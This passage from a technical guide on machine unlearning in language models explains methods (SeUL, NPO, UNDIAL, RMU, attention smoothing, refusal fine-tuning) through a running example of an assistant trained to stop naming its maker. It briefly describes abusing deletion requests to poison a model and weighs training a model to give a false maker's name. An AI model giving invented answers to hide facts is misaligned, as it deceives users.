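Suppose the original model answers, "I'm an AI assistant built by Fenwick Labs, and I can help with your mortgage." Only the name "Fenwick Labs" is sensitive. Training that lowers the probability of the whole reply also makes the model less likely to say that it is an AI assistant or that it can help.

Selective unlearning avoids this by applying the loss only to marked stretches of text, or spans. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Forgetting*, introduced a method of this kind, SeUL. In the notation used earlier, with $S$ as the set of marked spans in a reply, it minimises

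$$L_{\text{SeUL}}(\theta) = \sum_{s \in S} \sum_{t \in s} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Ordinary fine-tuning puts a minus sign in front of the logarithm. This sum has no minus sign, so minimising it lowers the probability of the marked tokens. For Orla, it is worth marking all three tokens of "Fenwick Labs", because if training lowered only the probability of "Fen", a customer who typed "Is it Fen-something?" might still get the rest.

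Wang and colleagues compared SeUL with the whole-passage method of Jang and colleagues, training models with each until they reached the same forgetting threshold on 32 passages. SeUL's advantage was mainly in dialogue. In a model with 125 million weights, the word overlap between the model's replies and reference replies started at 7.4, fell to 1.1 with the whole-passage method and ended at 7.8 with SeUL. The gap was much smaller for Llama 2 7B, where overlap fell from 13.2 to 9.7 with the whole-passage method and 10.4 with SeUL. For Mistral 7B, the whole-passage method scored slightly higher. These are old models, and the passages were web text rather than chat replies, so the benefit for a large current model may be modest.

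They also showed how someone could abuse a deletion request by adding the sentence "Trump is the 45th president of the United States" to every passage in the forget set. The model could no longer complete that sentence sensibly after whole-passage unlearning, but it could after SeUL.

The spans can be marked by people or by an automatic method. SeUL's automatic rule marks tokens to which the original model gives a below-average probability, because private details are assumed to be rare and therefore hard to predict. On 50 passages, it covered 72.0% of the spans that human annotators had marked, but it marked 13.7% of the text, compared with the annotators' 3.1%. Another method, in which ChatGPT finds the spans and then scores each one without seeing the rest of the passage, covered 75.1% of the annotators' spans.

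The automatic rule would probably fail for Orla. Suppose the seven tokens in the reply "I was built by Fenwick Labs" have probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.95, 0.92, 0.99 and 0.99. The average log-probability corresponds to about 0.72, so the rule marks "I was built" but not the company's name, which identity fine-tuning has made the most predictable part of the sentence. Fenwick Labs has only 90 questions, so it can mark the names by hand.

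### Choosing questions that should stay answerable

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) divides retain data into a neighbour set, which is close in meaning to the forget set, and a world set of general knowledge. *Opt-Out* (2024) argues that general questions alone may fail to separate a person from related information, so it picks ten neighbours for each person to be forgotten. Each neighbour's Wikipedia page must be among the most viewed and must link to the person's page, which must link back.

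Closeness in wording matters as well as closeness in meaning. *BLUR* (2025) replaced some of the wrong options in ordinary multiple-choice questions with words from the forget set. The correct option stayed the same, but some unlearned models began to answer wrongly or at random. Peleg and colleagues found something similar when they asked models for the first letter to appear twice in the word "Challenger". When the word had appeared only in the forget set, the models mostly got it wrong. SUITE's retain set covers these cases, and its categories can be adapted to Orla fairly directly.

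| What the question shares with the forget set | Example for Orla |
|---|---|
| The same company | "What does Fenwick Labs make?" |
| A similar subject | "What does the Northgate Institute study?" |
| The same form | "Who built ChatGPT?" |
| The same word | "How many letters are there in 'Fenwick'?" |
| A name supplied in the conversation | "Who wrote this press release?", with the text pasted in |
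| Nothing | "How do I report a lost card?" |

The row about a name supplied in the conversation is an addition meant to address the problem that *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* describes.

The original model can write the retain answers, since Orla is meant to behave as before, but someone should read them. If the model answers "What does Fenwick Labs make?" with "AI assistants, including me", training on that answer teaches the fact that the forget set is meant to remove. The answer "AI assistants, including Orla" avoids this.

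### Asking the model what it knows

A developer may still leave facts that the model knows out of the forget set, or include facts that it doesn't know. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both mistakes in *Confess What You Know* using TOFU, a widely used collection of questions about 200 fictitious authors. For each of 20 authors, they taught a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model ten facts, then targeted only five for removal. They used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training, with no retain set.

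After 60 steps, the average probability of the requested answers had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312. The average was still 0.624 for facts about the same authors that the request had left out, and 0.658 for answers about different authors, so unlearning had damaged the omitted facts only a little more than unrelated ones. For Orla, this suggests that questions about the developer won't remove the affiliation.

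Kim and colleagues then added five facts per author that the model had never learned. The requested answers ended up barely lower, at 0.292, but answers about other authors dropped to 0.412. They explain this with an approximation for how one small unlearning step changes the loss on some other set of questions $D$:

$$\Delta L_D \approx \eta \, (g_F \cdot g_D)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $g_F$ and $g_D$ are gradients, which list how quickly the loss on the forget set and on $D$ changes with each weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, unlearning one set damages performance on the other. The gradient overlapped little with that of the retain set for facts the model had learned, but overlapped heavily for facts it had never learned, where there was no specific knowledge to remove.

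Their remedy, CONFS, starts from the model's own answers. It prompts the model five times with only an author's name and a request for everything it remembers. GPT-4o breaks the replies into single facts, and the model then gets follow-up questions about details, such as the year of a book it has mentioned. GPT-4o turns the results into questions, the model answers each one five times, and CONFS drops the questions whose answers keep contradicting the recorded fact. The process takes about four minutes per author.

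Kim and colleagues compared the resulting forget set with three others: TOFU's original questions, a simple list of questions and answers that a model recalled freely, and a much larger set built with the method of RWKU, an earlier test. The table gives results for gradient ascent. F1 measures how well a set's facts match those the model had been taught, and the last two columns show how much of the correct answers the model still reproduced after unlearning. Before unlearning, the model scored about 0.98 in both columns.

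| Forget set | Questions | F1 | Target authors (lower is better) | Other authors (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TOFU questions | 400 | 0.983 | 0.542 | 0.566 |
| Free recall | 392 | 0.123 | 0.837 | 0.784 |
| RWKU recipe | 4,000 | 0.195 | 0.592 | 0.380 |
| CONFS | 300 | 0.402 | 0.374 | 0.847 |

The RWKU recipe produced over thirteen times as many questions as CONFS but did worse on both counts, so having more questions doesn't make up for asking about the wrong things. Surprisingly, CONFS also beat the original questions, which match the taught facts almost perfectly, so a good match can't be the whole explanation. CONFS asks for shorter answers with one fact each, which may also help.

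The advantage was smaller for real people. On ten public figures, gradient ascent left 0.060 of the target answers recoverable by plain questions with CONFS and 0.065 with RWKU's own forget set. When Kim and colleagues trained the TOFU model to refuse, again without a retain set, the score for other authors fell from 0.98 to 0.05 or less with every forget set, because the model had learned to refuse questions about nearly everyone.

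Fenwick Labs already knows the true facts about Orla, so it needs CONFS less than someone handling a stranger's request would. It could still ask the original model to describe itself a few dozen times. The replies might contain details that nobody had listed, such as a founder's name or an old project title, any of which could reveal the maker.

### When the developer knows exactly what to suppress

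Jha and colleagues studied the same choice for requests to stop a model from reciting songs and books. Their test, CleanSlate, contains 4,616 songs and 50 books. They gave a model 100 characters of a work and counted the next 100 as extractable if the model assigned that exact continuation a probability of at least 0.001. For each of six models, they asked for 50 works to be suppressed and checked whether the model could still recite the others.

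Searching large training corpora for matching text produced weak forget sets. With SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, the number of extractable passages fell by 21–22% on average for the requested works, but also by 23–26% for the works the models were supposed to keep. Jha and colleagues then built the forget set directly from the passages they would test. Extraction fell by 99.4% for the requested works and by 86.3% for the works meant to be kept. Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 10.4 percentage points across six tests of general ability.

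Like a tester who knows the exact passages, Fenwick Labs knows which words Orla shouldn't say. The result is a warning that knowing the words doesn't confine the damage to them. Lyrics may be an especially bad case because songs share so many phrases, but an assistant's answers about itself also share many phrases. Training against "I was built by Fenwick Labs" might also disturb "I'm an AI assistant", which the bank wants Orla to keep saying.

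The training method mattered as much as the forget set. Jha and colleagues tested three methods on the same forget sets from one of the search tools and averaged the results over three models. Extraction of the requested works fell by 10.5% with SimNPO, by 32.8% with RMU and by 98.2% with UNDIAL, which trains a model towards its own predictions after lowering the scores of the unwanted tokens. UNDIAL also cut extraction of the other works by 83.5%. A forget set that seems ineffective with one method may work with another, so Fenwick Labs can't judge its 90 questions until it has chosen a training method.

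## Training that lowers the probability of the sensitive answer

Fine-tuning made "Fenwick Labs" Orla's usual answer to "Who built you?" by raising its probability in small steps. The simplest way to unlearn the answer is to take the same kind of steps in the opposite direction. This can lower the probability quickly, but it can ruin the model soon afterwards. Most later methods try to lower the probability without that damage.

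### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training uses the gradient to move the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. Gradient ascent moves them the other way, using only the forget set. If $D_F$ is the forget set, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it and $\eta$ the step size, then

$$L_F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\left[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_F(\theta)$$

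"Fenwick Labs" starts with a probability of 0.90 and a loss of about 0.1. At a probability of one in a thousand the loss is 6.9, and at one in a million it is 13.8. A further drop to one in a billion would add another 6.9, though no customer would notice the difference. As *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out, the loss has no upper limit, so the method never finishes.

The push also gets stronger as training goes on. A model gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

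$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Gradient ascent pushes down the sensitive token's logit in proportion to $1 - p$. For "Fen", that factor rises from 0.08 at the start, when the token's probability is 0.92, to 0.99 once the probability has fallen to 0.01. The push is therefore strongest when the answer is already very unlikely, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning it weakens as training goes on. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) leaves plain gradient ascent out of its comparison of 14 methods because it never stabilizes. In a demonstration run, the loss on retain answers exploded within tens of steps, and the model ended with a utility score of 0.000.

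Other answers get worse because they depend on many of the same weights. A rising loss does not mean that the fact is gone. According to *Unlearners Can Lie*, the loss also rises if training simply boosts the logits of other tokens. Orla might answer questions about itself with a row of commas and still store its connection to Fenwick Labs in its weights.

In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) used gradient ascent to stop a small model, OPT-1.3B, from giving harmful replies. After about 200 batches of training, the loss on the unwanted replies had passed 60, which corresponds to a probability of around $10^{-26}$, yet the model still gave harmful replies. This is probably because the loss covers only the exact replies in the forget set, and the model can say something harmful in many other ways. After about 1,000 batches, the model answered harmful prompts with only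 blank space, but it also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. Yao and colleagues accepted nonsense as an answer to a harmful prompt because they had no examples of good answers and wanted to stop the bad ones using little compute, but it would hardly be acceptable from a bank's customer service assistant.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tried gradient ascent on TOFU's fictitious authors and found no pattern that would predict when to stop training in a new case. When they trained a model to forget two of the authors, it was closest to a retrained model at the sixth step and then got drastically worse.

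### Two restraints

Nearly every practical method also trains on the retain set. The simplest way is to add the ordinary training loss on retain answers, a combination known as gradient difference. Another is to penalise the model for drifting from the original model on the same questions. Let $D_R$ be the retain set and $P_0$ the original model's probabilities. With both restraints, training minimises

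$$L(\theta) = -L_F(\theta) + \lambda L_R(\theta) + \mu K_R(\theta)$$

$$L_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_R}\left[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

$$K_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_R}\left[\sum_{t}\sum_{v} P_0(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{P_0(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

Here $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strengths of the two restraints. Many methods use only one restraint. $K_R$ is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models' predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

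Suppose a customer asks how to report a lost card, and Orla's original model starts its reply with "Call" 60% of the time, "You" 30% of the time and something else 10% of the time. If the stored answer starts with "Call", the retain loss keeps falling as the probability of "Call" rises towards 1, even though that changes how Orla behaves. The KL term is lowest when the probabilities match the original 60%, 30% and 10%, so it better fits the aim of leaving other answers alone. But because the two models start out identical, the KL term has no effect until the model being trained has drifted from the original.

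In tests, Yao and colleagues found that the ordinary loss did not preserve normal answers well and that a KL term worked best. They also found that the retain set should have the same format as the forget set. If the forget set contains questions and answers but the retain set contains pages from books, the model can learn to behave differently according to the format without unlearning the content. Orla might then become evasive about every question, including those about lost cards.

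The restraints seem to work better on small forget sets. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent with a KL term to a chat version of Llama 2 7B that had learned the TOFU authors. The model's utility, on a scale of 0 to 100, started at about 76. It fell to 67.8 after forgetting two authors (40 questions), 20.1 after ten (200 questions) and 54.4 after twenty, so the damage doesn't grow steadily with the size of the task. Orla's 90 training questions lie between the first two cases, though they concern only three facts.

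### An early framework for dialogue

Chen and colleagues combined these ideas in an early framework for chat models. Its scoring model rates answers for harm, made-up content or leaked information, and answers that score below a threshold go into the forget set.

The framework then trains the chat model with three losses. One is gradient ascent, which pushes the model away from the bad answers. Another pulls it towards normal answers. To compute this loss, the method converts a collection of harmless answers into points in a high-dimensional space and takes their average, $c$. If $\phi$ is the conversion and $f_\theta(x)$ the model's answer, the loss is

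$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta; x) = \lVert \phi(f_\theta(x)) - c \rVert^2$$

A KL term on ordinary questions keeps the model's other replies stable. The framework also partly addresses the lack of a stopping point by giving each conversation very little weight once it meets its training objective, and ending training when all the conversations have met theirs.

The paper defines the first loss as the negative of cross-entropy (the usual training loss) and says that training should maximise it, which would make the bad answers more likely. The update rule correctly subtracts the gradient, which makes them less likely. The ratio in the printed KL formula is also inverted. Anyone reproducing the method from the paper would have to correct both the description of the first loss and the KL formula.

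The results below are for ChatGLM2, a Chinese chat model. The similarity scores come from BLEURT, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. The comparison method is ordinary fine-tuning on safe or correct answers.

| Test of ChatGLM2 | Original model | Unlearned model | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to old harmful answers (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Similarity on ordinary questions, same experiment (higher is better) | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
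| Similarity to old factual answers (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Leak rate for the targeted knowledge | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Plain fine-tuning did about as well without the added complexity. The averages rest on 50 randomly chosen samples, so differences of one or two hundredths mean little. The leak rate of zero is also uncertain, because a model that leaked in 6% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of showing no leaks in 50 tests. Chen and colleagues report that their method took half as long as the one from Yao and colleagues and about 1% as long as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a much more demanding form of training, but these comparisons don't show an advantage over plain fine-tuning.

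The loss that pulls towards normal answers would also need rethinking for Orla, because an average of harmless answers, mostly about cards and mortgages, is a poor guide to what an assistant should say about its maker. In the knowledge experiment, the unlearned model's replies were either irrelevant or statements that it did not know.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues wanted a push that would fade after the model had forgotten an answer. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. If $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the other, DPO minimises

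$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\beta$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The loss falls when the preferred reply becomes more likely than it was in the original model, and when the other reply becomes less likely.

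A forget set contains only replies to avoid. NPO therefore drops the term for the preferred reply and changes the constant in front. Let $r = P_\theta(y \mid x)/P_0(y \mid x)$, the answer's probability now divided by its original probability. The loss becomes

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

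The original model's probabilities are fixed, so the gradient of $\log r$ is the same as the gradient of $\log P_\theta$. Differentiating the loss brings down a factor of $\beta$, which cancels the one in front, and leaves

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[W\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

With $W$ fixed at 1, this would be gradient ascent. In NPO, $W$ slows the ascent separately for each example. The table shows this slowing as the probability of "Fenwick Labs" falls from 0.90.

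| Probability of "Fenwick Labs" | $r$ | $W$ with $\beta = 1$ | $W$ with $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.00009 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.57 |

With $\beta = 1$, training has almost stopped pushing down the probability of this answer by the time customers would hear it in about one conversation in a hundred, and it mostly affects answers to questions that still produce the name. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push at that point is still about three quarters of its original strength, so the method behaves much more like gradient ascent. The two methods become the same as $\beta$ approaches zero.

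Zhang and colleagues proved that this makes a large difference in a simplified setting, logistic regression with two possible answers and forget examples that overlap little. Under gradient ascent, the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under NPO, it grows with the logarithm of that number, so each tenfold increase in steps adds roughly the same distance. The proof doesn't cover language models, but their experiments with Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern. When forgetting 20 of the 200 TOFU authors, only NPO with a retain loss kept much of the model's utility while giving answers that a statistical test could not distinguish from a retrained model's.

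The retain loss protected other answers, and raising its weight from 0 to 2 also brought the answers about forgotten authors closer to the retrained model's. Raising it further to 5 undid some of that gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the usual shape of an answer while NPO changes the specific facts in it.

That explanation fits the observed replies, which were fluent sentences containing wrong facts. This is a good result on TOFU, because a model that had never seen an invented author would also have to make something up. For Orla, the equivalent would be "I was built by OpenAI." *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) notes that NPO gives a model examples of what to avoid but no preferred alternative.

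NPO slows down as the probability of the whole reply falls, so it can stop too early on long replies. If each token in a 20-token introduction falls to 80% of its original probability, $r$ is $0.8^{20}$, or about 0.01. With $\beta = 1$, NPO would nearly stop, even though "Fen" was still at 80% of its original probability. Applying the loss only to the company's name avoids this. SimNPO instead divides the reply's log-probability by its length and drops the comparison with the original model.

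NPO also sets no target above zero for the probability of the sensitive answer. In *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025) found that training with gradient difference could push the loss on forgotten answers above that of a retrained model. They argue that current objectives lack a reliable stopping rule. Lowering the probability too far can reveal the secret. In the earlier test with four companies to choose from, a model that never picked Fenwick Labs would also give the tester a clue.

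Their remedy is to give another language model a few examples of how a retrained model responds, have it predict the other responses, and penalise the unlearned model for straying from those predictions. The full method also adjusts how strongly training acts on each example. When the task was to forget ten TOFU authors, adding the full method to NPO and a retain loss raised the p-value of a comparison with the retrained model from 0.09 to 0.79, where a higher value means less evidence of a difference. Fenwick Labs has no retrained Orla to take examples from, so it would have to write them itself.

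### Training towards a lowered score

UNDIAL has a built-in finishing point. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UNDIAL*, take the original model's logits at each position in the sensitive answer, subtract a fixed amount $\gamma$ from the logit of the token to forget, and convert the result back into probabilities. They then train the model to match these adjusted probabilities:

$$z'_v = z_v - \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[v = y_t], \qquad L_{\text{UNDIAL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\left[-\sum_t \sum_v p'_{t,v} \log P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

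The symbol $\mathbf{1}[v = y_t]$ equals 1 for the token to forget and 0 for all others, and $p'_{t,v}$ is the adjusted probability of token $v$ at position $t$. For "Fen", which starts at 0.92, the adjusted probability is

$$p' = \frac{0.92\,e^{-\gamma}}{0.92\,e^{-\gamma} + 0.08}$$

This comes to 0.36 for $\gamma = 3$ and about 0.0005 for $\gamma = 10$. The target is fixed during training, and the push disappears as the model approaches it.

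For each token, UNDIAL's training target changes only one logit, so the other tokens keep their proportions to one another. An earlier calculation for Orla made the same assumption about whole replies and found that two customers in five would hear another company's name. Fenwick Labs can compute the adjusted probabilities before training and see which names would replace the sensitive one.

Dong and colleagues compared the methods on text memorised by GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million weights. The table shows several strength settings for each method. Extraction measures how much of the memorised text the model still reproduces, and MAUVE measures how closely its writing resembles human text.

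| Method | Extraction (lower is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| Gradient ascent, moderate | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.489 |
| Gradient ascent, strong | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.404 |
| NPO, moderate | 0.114 | 0.685 | 0.515 |
| NPO, strong | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.421 |
| UNDIAL, moderate | 0.111 | 0.674 | 0.500 |
| UNDIAL, strong | 0.019 | 0.450 | 0.499 |

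At moderate strength, NPO and UNDIAL were almost equal. At high strength, NPO's writing broke down, while UNDIAL's got worse but remained usable. UNDIAL's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose from 17 to 66. Testing only a chatbot's accuracy can miss this kind of damage. Moderate gradient ascent lowered accuracy by barely a point on these tests, yet the model could no longer write normal text.

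UNDIAL needs no retain set. It also remained more stable when Dong and colleagues made several unlearning requests in a row, which would matter if other operators later asked Fenwick Labs to remove other names. But in the song-lyrics tests described earlier, it suppressed most of the songs that the models were supposed to keep.

Dong and colleagues also tried applying the loss only to nouns or named entities, picked out by an automatic parser. This preserved writing quality better. For Orla, the named-entity version would probably mark "Fenwick Labs" correctly, while SeUL's automatic rule would probably miss it.

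### Weakening the model's attention

Attention smoothing also trains towards a fixed target, but the target comes from a weakened copy of the model. As a language model processes text, attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. For each earlier token $i$, the model computes a score $s_i$ and turns the scores into weights. Zare Zade and colleagues divide the scores by an extra number $\tau$, called the temperature:

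$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Attention scores of 4, 2 and 0 give weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at the normal temperature of 1, and 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11 at a temperature of 2.3. The copy of the model with smoothed attention therefore draws less on the most heavily weighted words and more on the rest. The method trains the model to match this copy on the forget set, while a retain loss or KL term protects the other answers.

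The method relies on factual words being easier to disrupt than grammatical ones. To check this, Zare Zade and colleagues had GPT-4o label the words in TOFU answers as either factual or grammatical. Raising the temperature made the factual words much harder for the model to predict but affected words like "is" and "the" far less, so an answer could lose its facts and still be a grammatical sentence.

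They also tested the method on real people the model could already answer questions about. The next table gives results for ten TOFU authors and for these people, with a KL term added to every method. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better. For the real people, utility is measured on questions about other, comparable people. The forgetting score penalises repetitive text, which helps explain why gradient ascent can score close to zero.

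| Method | TOFU utility | TOFU forgetting | Real people: utility | Real people: forgetting | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.9 | 3.2 | 61.4 | 36.8 | 75.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 20.1 | 5.4 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 24.0 |
| NPO | 57.7 | 73.4 | 27.3 | 72.1 | 67.1 |
| Attention smoothing | 74.2 | 77.8 | 55.8 | 79.6 | 68.8 |

The utility scores for real people are the most relevant to Orla, which must keep answering questions about other AI companies. The model was supposed to retain its knowledge of these people, but NPO cut its score by more than half and attention smoothing cut it by less than a tenth. Both methods also made the model worse at maths.

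On a set of news articles, smoothing removed wording more thoroughly than facts. A score for reciting the forgotten articles fell from 57.9 to 8.8, below the retrained model's 20.2. But a score for answering questions about them fell only from 64.4 to 46.8, above the retrained model's 32.8. The second result matters more here because the bank's customers will ask Orla questions and won't ask it to recite a document.

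The method may also work less well on an answer as heavily trained as Orla's. The model has learned to give the same name in response to many wordings of the question, so it may still produce "Fenwick Labs" when its attention is less precise. Fenwick Labs can test this before training anything by raising the temperature in a copy of Orla and asking who built it. If the copy still gives the name, training another model to match it won't help.

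### Disturbing the internal representations

RMU acts on a model's activations and doesn't use its output probabilities. Following the descriptions in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at one chosen layer and $h_0(x)$ those of the original model. The loss is

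$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_F}\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_R}\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2$$

The first part moves the activations for forget-set text towards a meaningless point. This point lies in a random direction $u$, fixed before training, at a distance set by $c$. The second part keeps activations for retain-set text where they were, with $\alpha$ setting its strength. Later layers then receive scrambled input when the sensitive subject comes up. The best value of $c$ depends on the original size of the activations, so a variant called Adaptive RMU scales the target to match.

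Researchers designed this approach to remove dangerous knowledge. An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that introduced RMU, describes a forerunner called CUT. It compared the model's activations for prompts such as "You are a novice at penetration testing" and "You are an expert at penetration testing", then moved the activations towards the novice version instead of in a random direction. In Zephyr 7B, CUT reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the model lost much of its knowledge of virology and computer security, the ordinary subjects closest to the target.

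CUT worked better when the retain set was general Wikipedia text, because text on related subjects could teach the model the forgotten material again. That is a bad sign for Orla, whose retain set is full of closely related questions that Fenwick Labs can't easily avoid. In most chat models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it, so with the same system prompt, the activations for "Who built" are identical in "Who built you?" and "Who built ChatGPT?" If the loss covers the question as well as the answer, one part of the loss moves those activations towards a random point while the other part holds them in place.

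RMU also doesn't let the bank choose what its assistant tells customers in place of the sensitive answer. Nonsense may be tolerable when someone asks how to make a pathogen, but it would make the bank's assistant look broken. In the *Challenger* tests, a model trained with RMU still gave each fact in response to at least one wording of the prompt.

### Which method suits Orla

Published rankings don't settle which method to use. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on eight methods and ranked SimNPO first, though they warn that the ranking method has limitations. Xu and colleagues explain that rankings depend heavily on the scoring. RMU suppressed the memorised answers more than SimNPO did but lost more utility. Gradient difference also suppressed them strongly, but it scored badly on privacy because the resulting model behaved differently from one trained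 without the data. When privacy was left out of the average, the ranking favoured gradient difference. Yet when Zare Zade and colleagues used it to make a model forget ten TOFU authors, the model's utility was only 29 afterwards. Differences in models, settings and scores probably explain why the results differ.

The bank wants a low leak rate, fluent replies and correct answers about other companies, and cares little whether an expert could detect the unlearning. These priorities make RMU a poor fit. NPO applied only to the marked names is a reasonable first attempt, because it worked well in the *Challenger* tests with a forget set that had varied wordings. An advantage of UNDIAL and attention smoothing is that Fenwick Labs can inspect the target before training. If the most likely replacement is another company's name, Fenwick Labs will need to train Orla on a better answer.

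## Training a replacement answer

A developer can control what customers hear in place of "Fenwick Labs" by writing a replacement answer and training the model to give it.

Unlearning tends to go badly when the replacement answer is left to chance. In *GUARD*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that gradient ascent on a small model sharply raised the probability of alternative facts but shifted hardly any probability to words of refusal. *TULIP* (2026) reports that models trained with NPO or gradient difference sometimes changed only the form of the answer. In Orla's case, the reply might change from "Fenwick Labs" to "I come from a company called Fenwick Labs".

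Copying the reference model would not help much either. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) questioned a model that had not been trained on some of TOFU's fictitious authors. GPT-4o judged that the model made up answers to 74% of the questions about them. Yuan and colleagues recommend that an unlearned model either avoid the subject or say that it doesn't know.

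### Four replies for Orla

The table compares four replies to "Who built you?" Detectability here means how easily an outsider can tell that someone has trained the model to withhold something.

| Reply | Usefulness | Truthfulness | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't share which company built me." | Gives no name, but the customer knows to ask the bank | True | High, because the reply admits it |
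| "I don't know who built me." | A dead end | True only if the fact is gone | Moderate |
| "I'm the bank's assistant, and I can help with cards and mortgages." | Enough for most customers | True, but evasive if the customer asks again | Low until the customer asks again |
| "Quillmere AI built me." (an invented company) | Sends the customer to the wrong place | False | Low until someone looks the company up |

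An assistant that claims not to know who built it looks odd if it can say who built ChatGPT, especially since the recent models in Variengien's tests could name their own family without a system prompt. An invented maker is harder to spot, but the model then has to invent an address and a founder when the customer asks for them. *Unlearners Can Lie* rejects such substitutes because they mislead users more than an admission of uncertainty does.

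The bank can accept high detectability because customers learn very little from finding out that it keeps its supplier confidential. For the woman whose address is in the weights, "I don't know" could be safer, because a stalker might infer from "I can't discuss her" that she had asked for protection.

Orla could also use two of these replies, describing its role when a customer asks "Who are you?" and refusing when the customer asks which company built the model. The description should depend on the system prompt. If Fenwick Labs trained Orla to say "I'm the bank's assistant" under every prompt, Orla would claim to work for a bank even when an airline was using it.

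### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The simplest method keeps the questions in the forget set and swaps their answers for replies from a prepared collection $R$. Training then works in the ordinary direction:

$$L_{\text{IDK}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_F,\; r \in R}\left[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x)\right]$$

The collection usually holds about 100 wordings. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) samples from that many so that the model doesn't learn to repeat one phrase. Someone should read the wordings first, because a standard list in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) includes "That hasn't been included in my training data," which would be a specific false claim if Orla said it about its maker. The same paper adds polite refusals that refer to the question, and these would suit a bank better.

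The loss contains no term for the old answer, so training can suppress that answer while leaving most of its token probabilities unchanged. Suppose training makes Orla begin its reply with "I" almost every time, so that the probability of "Fen" falls from 0.92 to 0.001. The model will then hardly ever output "Fenwick Labs". But "wick" still has a probability of 0.99 after "Fen", and so does "Labs" after "Fenwick", so the average probability of the three tokens falls only from 0.97 to 0.66. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that this training had little effect on the average token probability of the original answers. It mostly changes how a reply begins, and the rest of the fact may remain in the model.

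Covering many wordings of a question takes more work. *RULE* (2025) first trains the model to refuse, using only direct questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts. It then extends the refusals to other wordings through reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies instead of supplying them.

### Ranking the refusal above the old answer

In unlearning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the refusal $r$ as the preferred reply and the old answer $y$ as the other one. The loss given earlier then becomes $L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(m)\right]$, where the margin $m$ measures how far training has moved the two apart since the original model:

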